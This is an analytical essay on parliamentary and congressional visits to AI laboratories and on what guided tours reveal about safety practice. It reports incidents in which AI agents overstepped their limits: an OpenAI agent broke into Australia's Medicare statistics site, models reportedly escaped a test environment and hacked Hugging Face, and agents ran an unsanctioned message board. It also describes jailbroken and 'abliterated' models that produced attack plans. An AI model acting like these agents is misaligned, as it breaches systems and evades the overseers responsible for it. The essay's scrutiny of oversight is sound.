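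The word "safety" doesn't appear in this note. The closest thing is an admission, under technical work, that no one could fully comprehend the capabilities of the systems that could be created. The ethics entry is about half as long as the health entry, but it is more concrete than the Commons equivalent because DeepMind named things the committee could follow up later. DeepMind had helped to create the Partnership on AI, an industry forum, had set up an independent panel to review its healthcare work, and planned to have an internal ethics unit within a year. Knowing that these bodies existed wouldn't tell a visitor what they had found.

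Visitors had less to ask about in 2017, because a program that plays Breakout can't help anyone attack a computer network and AI companies weren't yet publishing safety frameworks.

Two months later, six members of the same committee visited Microsoft Research in Cambridge. The committee's note of this visit is much fuller and attributes views to named people. Asked whether to believe the hype, the laboratory's director, Christopher Bishop, replied that AI was overhyped but that software development was going through a real transformation. His deputy, Abigail Sellen, gave a talk on ethics that covered bias in algorithms and Microsoft's interest in models that are easier to understand.

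Microsoft's researchers also demonstrated InnerEye, software that marks tumours and healthy organs on medical scans. It analysed a test scan in 20 seconds, a job that normally takes between 90 minutes and two days. The researchers volunteered that cancer doctors would generally need to check and amend its work. The visitors learned through follow-up questions that the system didn't rely on deep learning, so Microsoft could train it on data from fewer than 200 people. They also learned that Microsoft had chosen not to let it learn from doctors' corrections, for privacy reasons.

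The committee's account of DeepMind could be thin because of what DeepMind offered, what the members asked or who took the notes, and an outsider can't tell which. The committee's usual style doesn't fully explain it.

### Visits since 2022

Most later visits are less well documented. EU Reporter's *EU digital acts* announced that the European Parliament's internal market committee would visit Google, Meta and other technology companies in Silicon Valley in May 2022. The subjects included AI, e-commerce and the gig economy. Table.Media's *Breton promotes European way of AI in California* (2023) reported that a delegation from the legal affairs committee went to Silicon Valley in June 2023 for talks that covered the rules on AI.

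The trade committee's trip to the San Francisco area, from 30 October to 1 November 2023, is much better documented. The European Parliament's *Verslag van een bezoek* (2023), the Dutch version of the mission report, came out within a month and includes a timetable, the job titles of company representatives, the subjects discussed and a list of follow-up actions. Five members attended about 12 meetings. They toured Tesla's factory and Apple's premises and spent two hours at Nvidia, whose chips many AI companies use to train their models. At Nvidia they met three people whose titles suggest they were not there as engineers: the head of technology policy, the head of EU government relations and the global head of "AI Nations".

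The programme didn't include a frontier laboratory, and the discussions were mainly about trade, economic security and China. AI rules also came up, and the delegation reported broad agreement among the people it met that non-binding codes of conduct wouldn't be enough to ensure adequate AI safety. Its report doesn't identify who agreed. The delegation met trade unionists, academics and a state senator as well as Silicon Valley companies, and agreement from Nvidia's policy team would have been much more surprising than agreement from the union.

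The Parliament's industry committee was in the area at almost the same time and shared two of the meetings. No published report of its trip or the legal affairs committee's has turned up. That week the internal market committee, which shared responsibility for the EU's AI Act, went to Washington instead. Its members expected to meet members of Congress, federal officials, NGOs and think tanks, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Week Ahead 30 October* (2023). *EU lawmakers claim US visit helped smooth differences on tech regulation* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the committee returned to the United States in February 2025 to meet policymakers and other stakeholders.

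In 2026 Anthropic appeared before the European Parliament's internal market committee. The members had asked to hear from Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, but the company sent someone else, which displeased them, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. A company can sometimes choose the speaker even when legislators are the hosts.

There is no known record of a German Bundestag committee visiting a frontier laboratory. The closest document, published by the Bundestag, is the German government's reply to a question about its own contacts with OpenAI, Google, Meta and other technology companies since May 2025. The question did not cover contacts by members of parliament, and the government warned that its data might be incomplete.

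American legislators can be vague about their trips too. After the Bay Area mission of May 2026, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer published photographs of him and his two colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, at the College of San Mateo and with Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford's AI institute. The press release also mentions start-up founders and "companies", but doesn't name any. Gottheimer called the trip "an unfiltered look" at breakthroughs and risks, a claim that is hard to judge without the companies' names.

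The table lists visits with some public record of the hosts or subjects, including the sponsored staff trip that stopped at Anthropic in June 2025. It doesn't cover the Dutch lower house, British committee visits after 2017 or MEPs' visits to laboratories since 2025, so the lack of entries for these isn't evidence that no visits took place.

| Date | Visitors | Hosts | Demonstrations | Safety material | Public record |
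|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2016 | 3 members of the Commons Science and Technology Committee | DeepMind | Video of an Atari-playing agent | One sentence on safety, two on ethics | Official note |
| 13 September 2017 | 8 members of the Lords AI committee | DeepMind | Program playing Breakout | Nothing under that name; an entry on ethics | Official note |
| 16 November 2017 | 6 members of the Lords AI committee | Microsoft Research, two start-ups and a university centre | Scan-marking software; tools for blind people | Talk on ethics; limits of the scan software | Official note |
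| 23–27 May 2022 | European Parliament internal market committee | Google, Meta, Apple and others | Unknown | Unknown | Announcement before the trip |
| June 2023 | European Parliament legal affairs committee | Unclear | Unknown | AI rules discussed | Press report; no mission report found |
| 30 October–1 November 2023 | 5 members of the European Parliament trade committee | Tesla, Apple, Nvidia, Mozilla and others | Site tours | AI rules discussed | Mission report with timetable |
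| June 2025 | Congressional staff on a sponsored trip | Anthropic, among others | "Demonstration of AI technology" (planned) | Unknown | Itinerary |
| May 2026 | 3 members of the US House | Universities, a national laboratory and unnamed companies | Unknown | Unknown | Press release |

The table contains no visit to the offices of OpenAI or xAI. Only the two DeepMind notes record what a frontier laboratory told visiting legislators about safety, and the newer one describes a visit nine years ago. Better recent evidence comes from Washington, where one House committee and its staff saw a government demonstration and received three company briefings within about three weeks.

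### Models without safeguards

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all members of the House to a closed-door demonstration of AI models that answer requests ordinary chatbots refuse. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security centre that studies how terrorists use new technology. No AI company ran the session. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account.

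The committee called the models "jailbroken", which can mean two things. A user can jailbreak a chatbot by wording a request to get around safeguards that are still in place. But NCITE also used "abliterated" models, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that produces refusals. This normally requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can do it to models with published weights, but not to Claude or ChatGPT unless their weights leak. The officials classed Claude and ChatGPT as "censored" models, meaning those with built-in protections.

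Members could directly question the models, which came from the United States and abroad. The presenters concealed the models' names. NCITE also gave reporters a comparison in which researchers asked a censored model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one produced a plan. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, told reporters that he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds.

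The members quoted afterwards were alarmed. August Pfluger called it "really scary", and Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain. According to Axios, Ogles also said that Congress was "light years behind" on AI. Members told reporters that the session had made regulation feel more urgent to them. All the members quoted in these two accounts are Republicans, although the session was bipartisan, so it's unclear how Democrats reacted.

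The demonstration was effective partly because it was so simple. Members could see what the safeguards did by using models that lacked them. The demonstration was weaker as evidence of danger, because a quick, fluent answer isn't necessarily correct, and neither account mentions anyone checking whether the plans would work or how much they added to what a search engine could find. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did have experts check the results when it covertly tested four commercial models in spring 2026, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

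Hiding the models' names also kept members from knowing which developers to question. The presenters had some stake in the members' reaction, since a counterterrorism centre would like members to take its subject seriously, just as a company would.

### Company briefings for the same committee

The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to the same committee's staff. These were separate from the demonstration and covered the companies' own newest models, including what the models meant for essential services with small budgets. Axios reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. The briefings also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

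Both companies described the briefings as part of wider contact with Congress. OpenAI said it had held several that week with House and Senate committees, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff. Because the sessions were classified, outsiders don't know what the aides heard about safeguards.

On 13 May Anthropic returned to show members a live demonstration of Mythos identifying software vulnerabilities and reasoning through them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). An aide said it was one of the first live demonstrations of the model to Congress. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, citing The Hill, identified the presenters as Logan Graham, from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy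 team. Members could therefore put technical questions to someone who did the testing, which the MEPs at Nvidia probably couldn't. But several of the most relevant members missed the session, including Ogles; Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee; and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee.

The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models so they could find and fix flaws before criminals or foreign adversaries exploited them. Members asked whether CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was using Mythos. They also asked about Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A second person familiar with the session said attendees had also discussed safeguards for advanced models, computing power, and keeping advanced chips from China. Neither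 source described a particular safeguard or mentioned a demonstration of one.

Both the NCITE and the Mythos sessions showed members an AI system doing something dangerous. After NCITE's demonstration, members talked publicly about guardrails. After Anthropic's Mythos session, the aide talked publicly about getting advanced models into more government agencies, which would also benefit Anthropic's business. It would be unfair to attribute this response to salesmanship alone, because a model that finds flaws can help defenders and the aide may already have held this view. One anonymous aide also can't speak for a whole committee. Still, a company that demonstrates a dangerous ability is also demonstrating a product, which government customers may want more because the ability is alarming.

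No public account of the April and May sessions mentions a company explaining how its own safeguards had failed. Ogles and Ramirez asked for such an explanation in August, after OpenAI's models reportedly escaped from a test environment. They announced in the House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) that they had written to Sam Altman to request a briefing on how the models had got around the safeguards and why OpenAI hadn't noticed sooner.

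## What a guided visit can and cannot establish

A guided visit can show that a safety practice exists, but it can rarely show that staff follow it when nobody is watching. A legislator can learn that a laboratory has a red team, how the team works and whom to call with later questions, but will find it much harder to learn whether the company listened to the team before its last release.

### What visitors take away

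Visits are probably most useful as preparation. A visitor who has heard engineers explain how testing a model before release differs from monitoring it afterwards will follow a hearing better and notice sooner when a witness answers a question about one with a fact about the other. A demonstration gives visitors a sense of what a model can do but a poor idea of how often it fails, because hosts tend to demonstrate things that work.

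A guided visit may be most useful for helping visitors ask better questions. For example, the peers who visited Microsoft Research in 2017 could hardly have thought of their follow-up questions about its scan-marking software without first seeing it.

A guided visit doesn't show what the laboratory does on an ordinary day. The host knows the date of the visit, chooses the room and can brief the staff. If a company shows visitors a written rule that engineers must stop a test when a model reaches the open internet, the rule may be genuine, and the engineer who explains it may believe that everyone obeys it. The visitors still don't know what staff did the last time this happened late at night, just before a deadline. They could learn that from records that staff made at the time for their own use, such as alarm logs and minutes of release decisions. An unannounced visit would also help, but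 few hosts would agree to one.

### When silence is informative

Selective disclosure means showing true but favourable information and leaving out the rest. For example, a company that tested a safeguard five times might show visitors only the one test the safeguard passed. The company hasn't lied, so the practice is hard to detect and awkward to complain about.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments that selective disclosure should often fail. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Sensible buyers treat silence as a bad sign, which pushes nearly every seller to disclose.

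Visitors can sometimes infer a laboratory's score from its decision to withhold it. Suppose assessors have scored ten laboratories on how they handle incidents, one laboratory at each score from 1 to 10, and each can show visitors its score sheet or withhold it. If all ten withheld their sheets, visitors would assume the average, 5.5. Laboratories with 6 or more do better by showing their sheets, so they show them. Visitors then know that the rest scored between 1 and 5, and they assume 3. Now the laboratories with 4 and 5 gain by showing theirs. The assumed score falls to 2 and then to 1.5, until only the laboratory with a score of 1 has no reason to show its sheet, and visitors can work out its score without seeing it.

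This reasoning depends on conditions that a laboratory visit often doesn't meet. The company must be able to prove its claims, but much of what visitors hear comes without proof. Disclosure must be harmless to the company, but the company may have honest reasons to keep security details private. Visitors must also know that the score sheet exists. Otherwise they won't notice that it was withheld, and they will go on assuming a score of 5.5 for a laboratory that scored 1.

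Even well-informed visitors can misjudge a silent laboratory if some laboratories have nothing to show. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. Suppose the example also includes ten laboratories of the same range of quality that nobody has ever scored. These have no choice but to stay silent, so the laboratories that scored 1 to 4 can hide among them. The quality of these 14 silent laboratories adds up to 65 (55 for the unscored ones and 10 for the others), an average of about 4.6. The process stops there, because the four hidden laboratories are below that average and gain by keeping quiet, while a laboratory with a 5 still gains by showing its sheet. Visitors who reason perfectly will still rate the laboratory that scored 1 at about 4.6, because they can't tell whether it has a sheet.

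Direct questions make it harder for a company to hide a test. A company can leave a test out of a presentation without lying, but if asked about the test, it would have to lie to deny that it took place. Most companies would hesitate to lie to a legislator who might later call them as a witness. "Have you ever measured this?" is therefore often a better question than "Is this safe?"

### How far a convincing tour should change a visitor's mind

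Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to compare a tour with a stricter check. All the figures here are invented.

Imagine 200 laboratories, of which 100 are well run and 100 badly run, so a visitor who picks one at random starts with a 50% belief that it is well run. Well-run laboratories give a convincing tour 95% of the time and badly run ones 80% of the time. That makes 95 convincing tours at well-run laboratories and 80 at badly run ones, 175 in total. The chance that a laboratory with a convincing tour is well run is 95/175, or about 54%. As a formula:

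(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

Now replace the tour with a check that 90% of well-run laboratories pass and only 30% of badly run ones. There are 90 passes among the good laboratories and 30 among the bad, so the belief after a pass is 90/120:

(0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Passing the check is much better evidence of a good laboratory than an impressive tour is. Good laboratories do slightly worse on the check than on the tour, but most bad laboratories fail the check. Nearly all hosts give good tours, so a visitor who comes away impressed has learned little about the laboratory.

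The ratio of the pass rates for good and bad laboratories determines how far a pass moves the belief that a laboratory is good. The tour's ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, and the check's is 3. The tour's pass rates are 15 percentage points apart, but a check that 16% of good laboratories and 1% of bad ones passed would have the same gap and raise the belief to 94%. It would still be a poor test to run, because most good laboratories would fail it.

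More tours don't help much. A visitor would need seven convincing tours to move the belief further than one pass on the check does, and only if each tour were independent evidence. Seven tours of one laboratory with the same script provide closer to one tour's worth of evidence. An unconvincing tour is worth taking seriously, because only 5 good laboratories give one, compared with 20 bad ones, so the belief that the laboratory is good falls to 20%.

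Selective disclosure can also make a good check nearly uninformative. Suppose a company runs five separate checks of this kind and chooses which result to present. A badly run laboratory has a 70% chance of failing each check, but only a 17% chance of failing all five if the results are independent. So about 83% of badly run laboratories have at least one pass to show, as does practically every well-run one. A visitor who sees one pass chosen by the host should be about 55% confident that the laboratory is well run, hardly more than after the tour.

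Nobody knows the true pass rates for tours or for checks, so a visitor can't do this calculation for a particular company. The visitor can still ask whether a badly run laboratory would have struggled to provide each item on the programme.

### The Royal Free agreement

The Commons committee's note of its June 2016 visit to DeepMind describes the kidney app but doesn't mention the agreement under which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind patient records. The dates weaken one possible explanation for the omission, that DeepMind chose not to tell the committee about the agreement.

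The trust made the agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind. It covered about 1.6 million partial patient records with identifying information, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. *Google AI Has Access to Large Amounts of Patient Data* (Price, 2016) relayed New Scientist's report on the agreement on 29 April 2016. The magazine had obtained a copy of the agreement and said the collaboration went far beyond what DeepMind had announced. A Google spokesperson disputed this, telling MedCity News (2016) that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier.

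On either account, the agreement was public at least five weeks before the visit, so DeepMind could not have kept it secret from the members by then, and they could have asked about it. Perhaps they did, and the note-taker left it out.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report discusses patient data, but it draws on media commentary rather than anything members learned at DeepMind. The commentary concerned how much data the company could access, whether patients had consented and who owned the data. The report's footnote cites New Scientist, the Daily Mail, BBC News and the Daily Telegraph. In that passage the committee discusses the general problem of reusing personal data and welcomes the government's plan for a Council of Data Ethics, but doesn't judge the agreement.

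Asking might not have produced a correct answer. According to KirCCS, a cybersecurity research centre at the University of Kent, the trust at first wrongly stated that DeepMind would receive no data that could identify patients, then later corrected itself. The trust also told New Scientist that it was providing the data under strict rules and only for patients' direct care.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a different view. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announced on 3 July that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind the records. Among other shortcomings, the trust hadn't adequately told patients that their data would help to test the app. The finding was against the trust, which was responsible for the records, and not against DeepMind. The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis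 for the project, explain how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit that the regulator could publish. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) records that the trust signed a formal undertaking to bring its use of the data into line with the law.

A tour of the app could not have revealed any of this, because an app can work perfectly on records that a hospital had no proper basis for sharing. The members could have learned more by asking what patients had been told and requesting a copy of the notice. Powles and Hodson (2017) conclude in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* that the collaboration lacked clarity and openness. That is a fair criticism of the project as a whole, but it doesn't show that DeepMind concealed anything from the members that day.

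### The Medicare portal

Ten years later an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare statistics site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

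Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the Medicare incident until August. The company was then reviewing old training incidents after the discovery that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a search through what the company called billions of evaluation and training runs.

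If Australian MPs had toured OpenAI in July and asked whether its agents had broken into any of their government's systems, an honest host would have said they knew of no such case, because the company hadn't yet found the breach in its own records. It would have been better to ask whether anyone was checking for such breaches, and how.

A visit in late August would have been different, because OpenAI knew about the breach by then. It told the government at 2.42am on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before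 the government was formally told. If that is right, even a meeting at that level didn't bring the breach to light. The report doesn't establish whether Altman knew about it at the time.

Contact with the company was useful once officials knew what to ask about. The government wasn't confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Officials had received the email 12 days earlier.

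On 6 October an Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had waited to report the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him adding that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical people. Both explanations are plausible, and the company did eventually report itself. But Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have come to light.

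Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Visitors on a tour could easily hear the same claim and be shown a screen. To support the claim, Kwon said OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Outsiders can check this by asking the state government when it received the alert.

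Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins at Australian government sites. "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," he told the committee. This is better evidence than a statement that the company knows of no incidents, but its value depends on how likely the search was to find a break-in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the committee thought there was a 50% chance of an undiscovered break-in. If the search would catch 90% of break-ins and raised no false alarms, finding nothing would cut that chance to about 9%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance would still be about 44%. The number of transcripts doesn't show which case is closer, because a search can cover many transcripts and still miss most break-ins.

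In November the Australian government announced that it would make companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome that rule and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### Withheld, unasked or unknown

When visitors miss an important fact, the host may have withheld it, the visitors may not have asked about it, or the host may not have known it. The two cases show that the usual suspicion, that the host withheld it, is often wrong or impossible to establish. The Royal Free agreement was public by the time of the visit, so it is at least as likely that the visitors didn't ask about it. OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare breach in July. In late August it knew and hadn't told Australia, but its stated reasons suggest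 delay and poor judgement more than a plan to hide the breach permanently.

A clearer example of possible withholding is an episode in which OpenAI's agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), researchers concluded from the evidence that OpenAI employees probably knew and had shut the agents down, but the company apparently chose not to disclose it. Even the outside researchers OpenAI brought in to examine the Hugging Face breach worked within limits the company had set.

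Each kind of gap needs a different response. Preparation helps with unasked questions, and an afternoon reading the press cuttings would have been enough in the Royal Free case. If the host may not know the answer, visitors should ask how it searches for problems and how it knows the search works. Withholding is the hardest to deal with on a guided visit because visitors cannot compel an answer, but they can still name the document they want and record whether they got it.

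### Requests that separate good practice from bad

A useful request is one that a well-run laboratory can easily meet and a badly run one can't. "Do you take safety seriously?" fails this test. Asking for an example of a time when safety came first is only a little better, since any company that is a few years old can find one good story. The best-of-five calculation applies here too, so visitors should choose the example themselves, by naming a date or asking for the most recent one.

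| Request | What a well-run laboratory could show | Why a badly run one would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent safety test that a model failed, and the decision that followed | A dated result, the name of the person who decided, and the fix or the reason for going ahead | It may have no hard tests, or a failure that nobody acted on |
| The incident log for a week that the visitors choose on the day | Routine entries, including dull ones | Staff can't easily write a convincing log in a few minutes |
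| For each recent incident, the dates on which it happened, staff found it and the company told those affected | Short gaps, or an explanation for long ones | Long or missing dates expose weak detection or slow reporting |
| The share of deliberately planted incidents that the company's searches catch | A figure, with examples of what the searches missed | It has probably never measured this |
| A live trigger of the alarm for unauthorised internet use, at a moment the visitors choose | Someone on duty responds | The alarm may exist only on a slide |
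| A conversation with safety staff, without managers, about what they asked for and didn't get | Specific disagreements and how they ended | Managers may refuse, or staff may be too nervous to answer |

The failed test is probably the best place to start. A laboratory that tests its models hard will have many failures, so a failure doesn't count against the company, and a claim to have had none should worry visitors more. The decision afterwards shows whether the test affected what the company did and whether someone with authority to delay a release saw the result. A company could still rehearse its account of one failure, so visitors should also ask about the previous one.

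Dates are also informative, and interpreting them rarely takes technical knowledge. In the Medicare case, about 54 days passed between the break-in and the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded it, and another 29 passed before the company sent its email. The first interval bears on the company's monitoring and the second on its willingness to tell people, a distinction that the 83-day total would hide.

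If a log contains customers' data or details of an unfixed flaw, the host could redact those parts, show the page on a screen without handing over a copy, or let one technical adviser see it in confidence. A refusal means little on its own, but it is more informative if visitors ask every laboratory for the same items and most laboratories provide them. That brings the visit closer to Grossman and Milgrom's conditions, because the visitors then know what a company could have shown them.

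Written requests leave a record even when they fail. In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions about the Hugging Face breach, including when the agent began trying to get around the company's security, when it reached the internet, and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed first. The letter also asked OpenAI to publish the logs by 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late and without the logs, and on 2 September the Office of Rep. Casar publicly called the answer insufficient. The reply did reveal significant security errors, including a badly isolated test environment. Visitors could create a similar record by sending their list before the trip and publishing afterwards which items the company declined to show.

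## What visits contribute to reports, debates and bills

Visits have given legislators examples for their speeches and a page or two at the back of their reports. Recommendations or bill clauses that changed because of a visit are much harder to find. This may be because visits seldom change anything, or because the people who write reports and bills seldom record where an idea came from.

### A test of influence

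Four kinds of evidence would suggest that a visit influenced a report, speech or bill: the text cites the visit, it contains a fact or argument that its authors got only from the visit, its authors held a different position beforehand, or someone who went credits the visit with changing their mind.

Each of these signs of a visit's influence can mislead. A committee may cite a visit out of courtesy, and a legislator who credits one may just be thanking the hosts. People also change their positions because of elections and headlines. The use of information that only the host had is probably the best sign, because it is hard to explain otherwise, but it doesn't show that the information affected the conclusion.

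A visit can also matter even if it fails all four tests. Hall and Deardorff describe a kind of help that lets a friendly office get further with work it already wanted to do, which wouldn't change anyone's position. When a company makes the same claim on a visit and in a written submission, a committee's staff have good reason to cite the submission, because readers can look it up. A missing citation is therefore only weak evidence that the visit had no effect.

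The timing of a visit is weak evidence that it influenced a report or bill. Committees visit during an inquiry and publish at the end of it, so nearly every visit comes before a report. Bills often follow trips by coincidence. If, hypothetically, congressional staff returned from a sponsored AI trip every 30 days, about 23% of AI bills (7 days in every 30) would come out in the week after a return even if no trip ever affected a bill. A bill can also cause a trip, since an industry group that expects a bill has good reason to invite the staff who will handle it.

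### DeepMind in two British reports

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's 2016 report mentions the visit to DeepMind once in its main text, in a list of the inquiry's sources. The committee relied much more on DeepMind's written submission, which it cited in seven footnotes on subjects including the limits of AlphaGo, new kinds of work, digital skills, autonomous weapons and the company's ethics board.

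The main text overlaps with the note of the visit in a few places. Both mention the kidney app and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the committee's sources for the app were press articles, and the paper dates from after the visit. The main text also describes a move by AlphaGo that commentators took for a malfunction. Members had heard much the same story at DeepMind, but the committee cited a submission from the Global Priorities Project, a research group with links to Oxford. The note uses the strange moves to show that a program can teach human players something new, while the main text uses the move as an example of a decision that nobody can fully explain. If members did get the story from DeepMind, they didn't adopt the company's interpretation.

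The committee also described DeepMind's work with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. This is the most specific DeepMind safety research in the report, and the committee's source was a BBC article of 8 June, two days after the visit. The note of the visit doesn't mention the work. Either members didn't hear about it, or they did and the staff preferred a source readers could check.

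The committee's two main conclusions about governance were that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" and that a standing commission should examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. The report's footnotes cite sources other than the visit for these conclusions, though the first would have suited most AI companies. On 24 May, 13 days before the visit, the roboticist Rob Buckingham told the committee not to put "too much red tape" around driverless cars at the wrong time. The trade association techUK warned in writing that too much regulation could stifle innovation. The innovation charity Nesta had proposed a commission on machine intelligence in February, and research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge suggested one modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s. This part of the report mentions DeepMind only as an example of a company with an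 ethics board.

The committee wrote in its report that it wasn't clear whether companies, industry bodies and European institutions were learning from each other's work on ethics. According to the note of the visit, DeepMind had told members that it was discussing standards with other AI companies. That wouldn't have settled the matter, but the committee would probably have mentioned it if it had been using the visit as evidence.

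Two of the three visitors, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, were among the five members who agreed the final report, so the visit may have affected what they said in private. The minutes record only that the members agreed every paragraph. A researcher could look for rough evidence of an effect by comparing the visitors' questions at the two public hearings, one held before the visit and one after, allowing for the different witnesses.

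The 2018 report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is closer to what visitors heard at DeepMind. The note of the peers' visit includes an unattributed concern about premature regulation. In the report's summary, the committee called AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage" and preferred to rely on existing regulators. The peers also discussed a kite mark at DeepMind, and the committee later recommended a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI is making significant decisions.

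Neither resemblance is strong evidence that the visit shaped the report. The Commons committee had called sector-wide rules premature 18 months earlier, so the peers could have come across that view almost anywhere. A notice that a company is using AI differs from a mark certifying that its product meets a standard. The peers also had many other sources. The list of witnesses takes up about 12 pages of their report, compared with two for the note on DeepMind.

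The peers also reached some conclusions that DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, is unlikely to have asked for. They wanted the government and the competition authority to review how big technology companies use and might monopolise data, and they said regulators might have to prohibit opaque systems in sensitive areas. DeepMind had told them it aimed to build a general-purpose learning machine, but they decided that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence.

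### San Francisco in a Lords debate

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, mentioned a later visit when she opened a debate on the committee's report about large language models on 21 November 2024. She told the House that "some of us" had been in San Francisco, where they heard about efforts in California to legislate for frontier models, which had raised concerns among companies from "big tech to small start-ups" (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

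She did not say when the trip took place or who hosted it. She was probably referring to SB 1047, a California safety bill introduced in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. If so, the peers went to San Francisco after the committee had finished its report, which also came out in February. In that case, nothing they heard there could have affected the report's call for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models.

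The trip could still have affected the speech. Stowell cited California as an example of how hard it is to write safety rules that don't shut out smaller firms. She then asked the minister to confirm that any new tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. But she also listed a proportionate approach to regulation among the key findings of the February report. The San Francisco trip seems to have given her a new example to support a position the committee already held.

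Stowell reported that many American technology firms and investors had told the committee that Britain's sector-led approach was the right one, and that some investors were wary of the EU's. She used these views to argue against aligning with the EU for its own sake. She didn't say whether the committee had heard them in San Francisco or as part of its ordinary evidence. Companies' preferences help predict where they will invest, but they are poor evidence that a set of rules protects the public.

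In the same speech she warned of regulatory capture by established technology companies and objected to a minister's suggestion that such companies should be treated like nation states, so her visit had not made her an uncritical supporter.

Other speakers in the debate used evidence that is easier to trace. Baroness Featherstone quoted Dan Conway, the head of the Publishers Association, who had told the committee that developers were infringing copyright on a massive scale. A reader can find the transcript of Conway's evidence and judge whether she quoted him fairly, but nobody can check the account of the start-ups in San Francisco in the same way.

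The committee's next inquiry, on the growth of AI and creative technology firms, opened in September 2024. A trip to San Francisco would have suited the subject, but UK Parliament's *Scaling up* (2024) lists no note of a visit among the inquiry's publications, which include the committee's report of February 2025, the government's response and two letters.

### The Bay Area mission

American legislators can also credit a trip without saying what they learned on it. The co-chairs of the House Democratic commission on AI, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, described their two days in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 2026 as a way to build the commission's expertise and gather policy ideas. Gottheimer's office listed academics, students, educators, labour experts, start-up founders, companies and state officials among the people they met, a broader mix than on most sponsored trips.

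Gottheimer said that they came back with "a clearer picture" of what a federal framework for AI needed to look like. This suggests that the visit influenced them, but he didn't describe the picture. Lieu said it was important to learn from practitioners. Foushee wanted policies that put "people, labor, and human rights ahead of corporate interests", a view she probably held before she visited companies in California.

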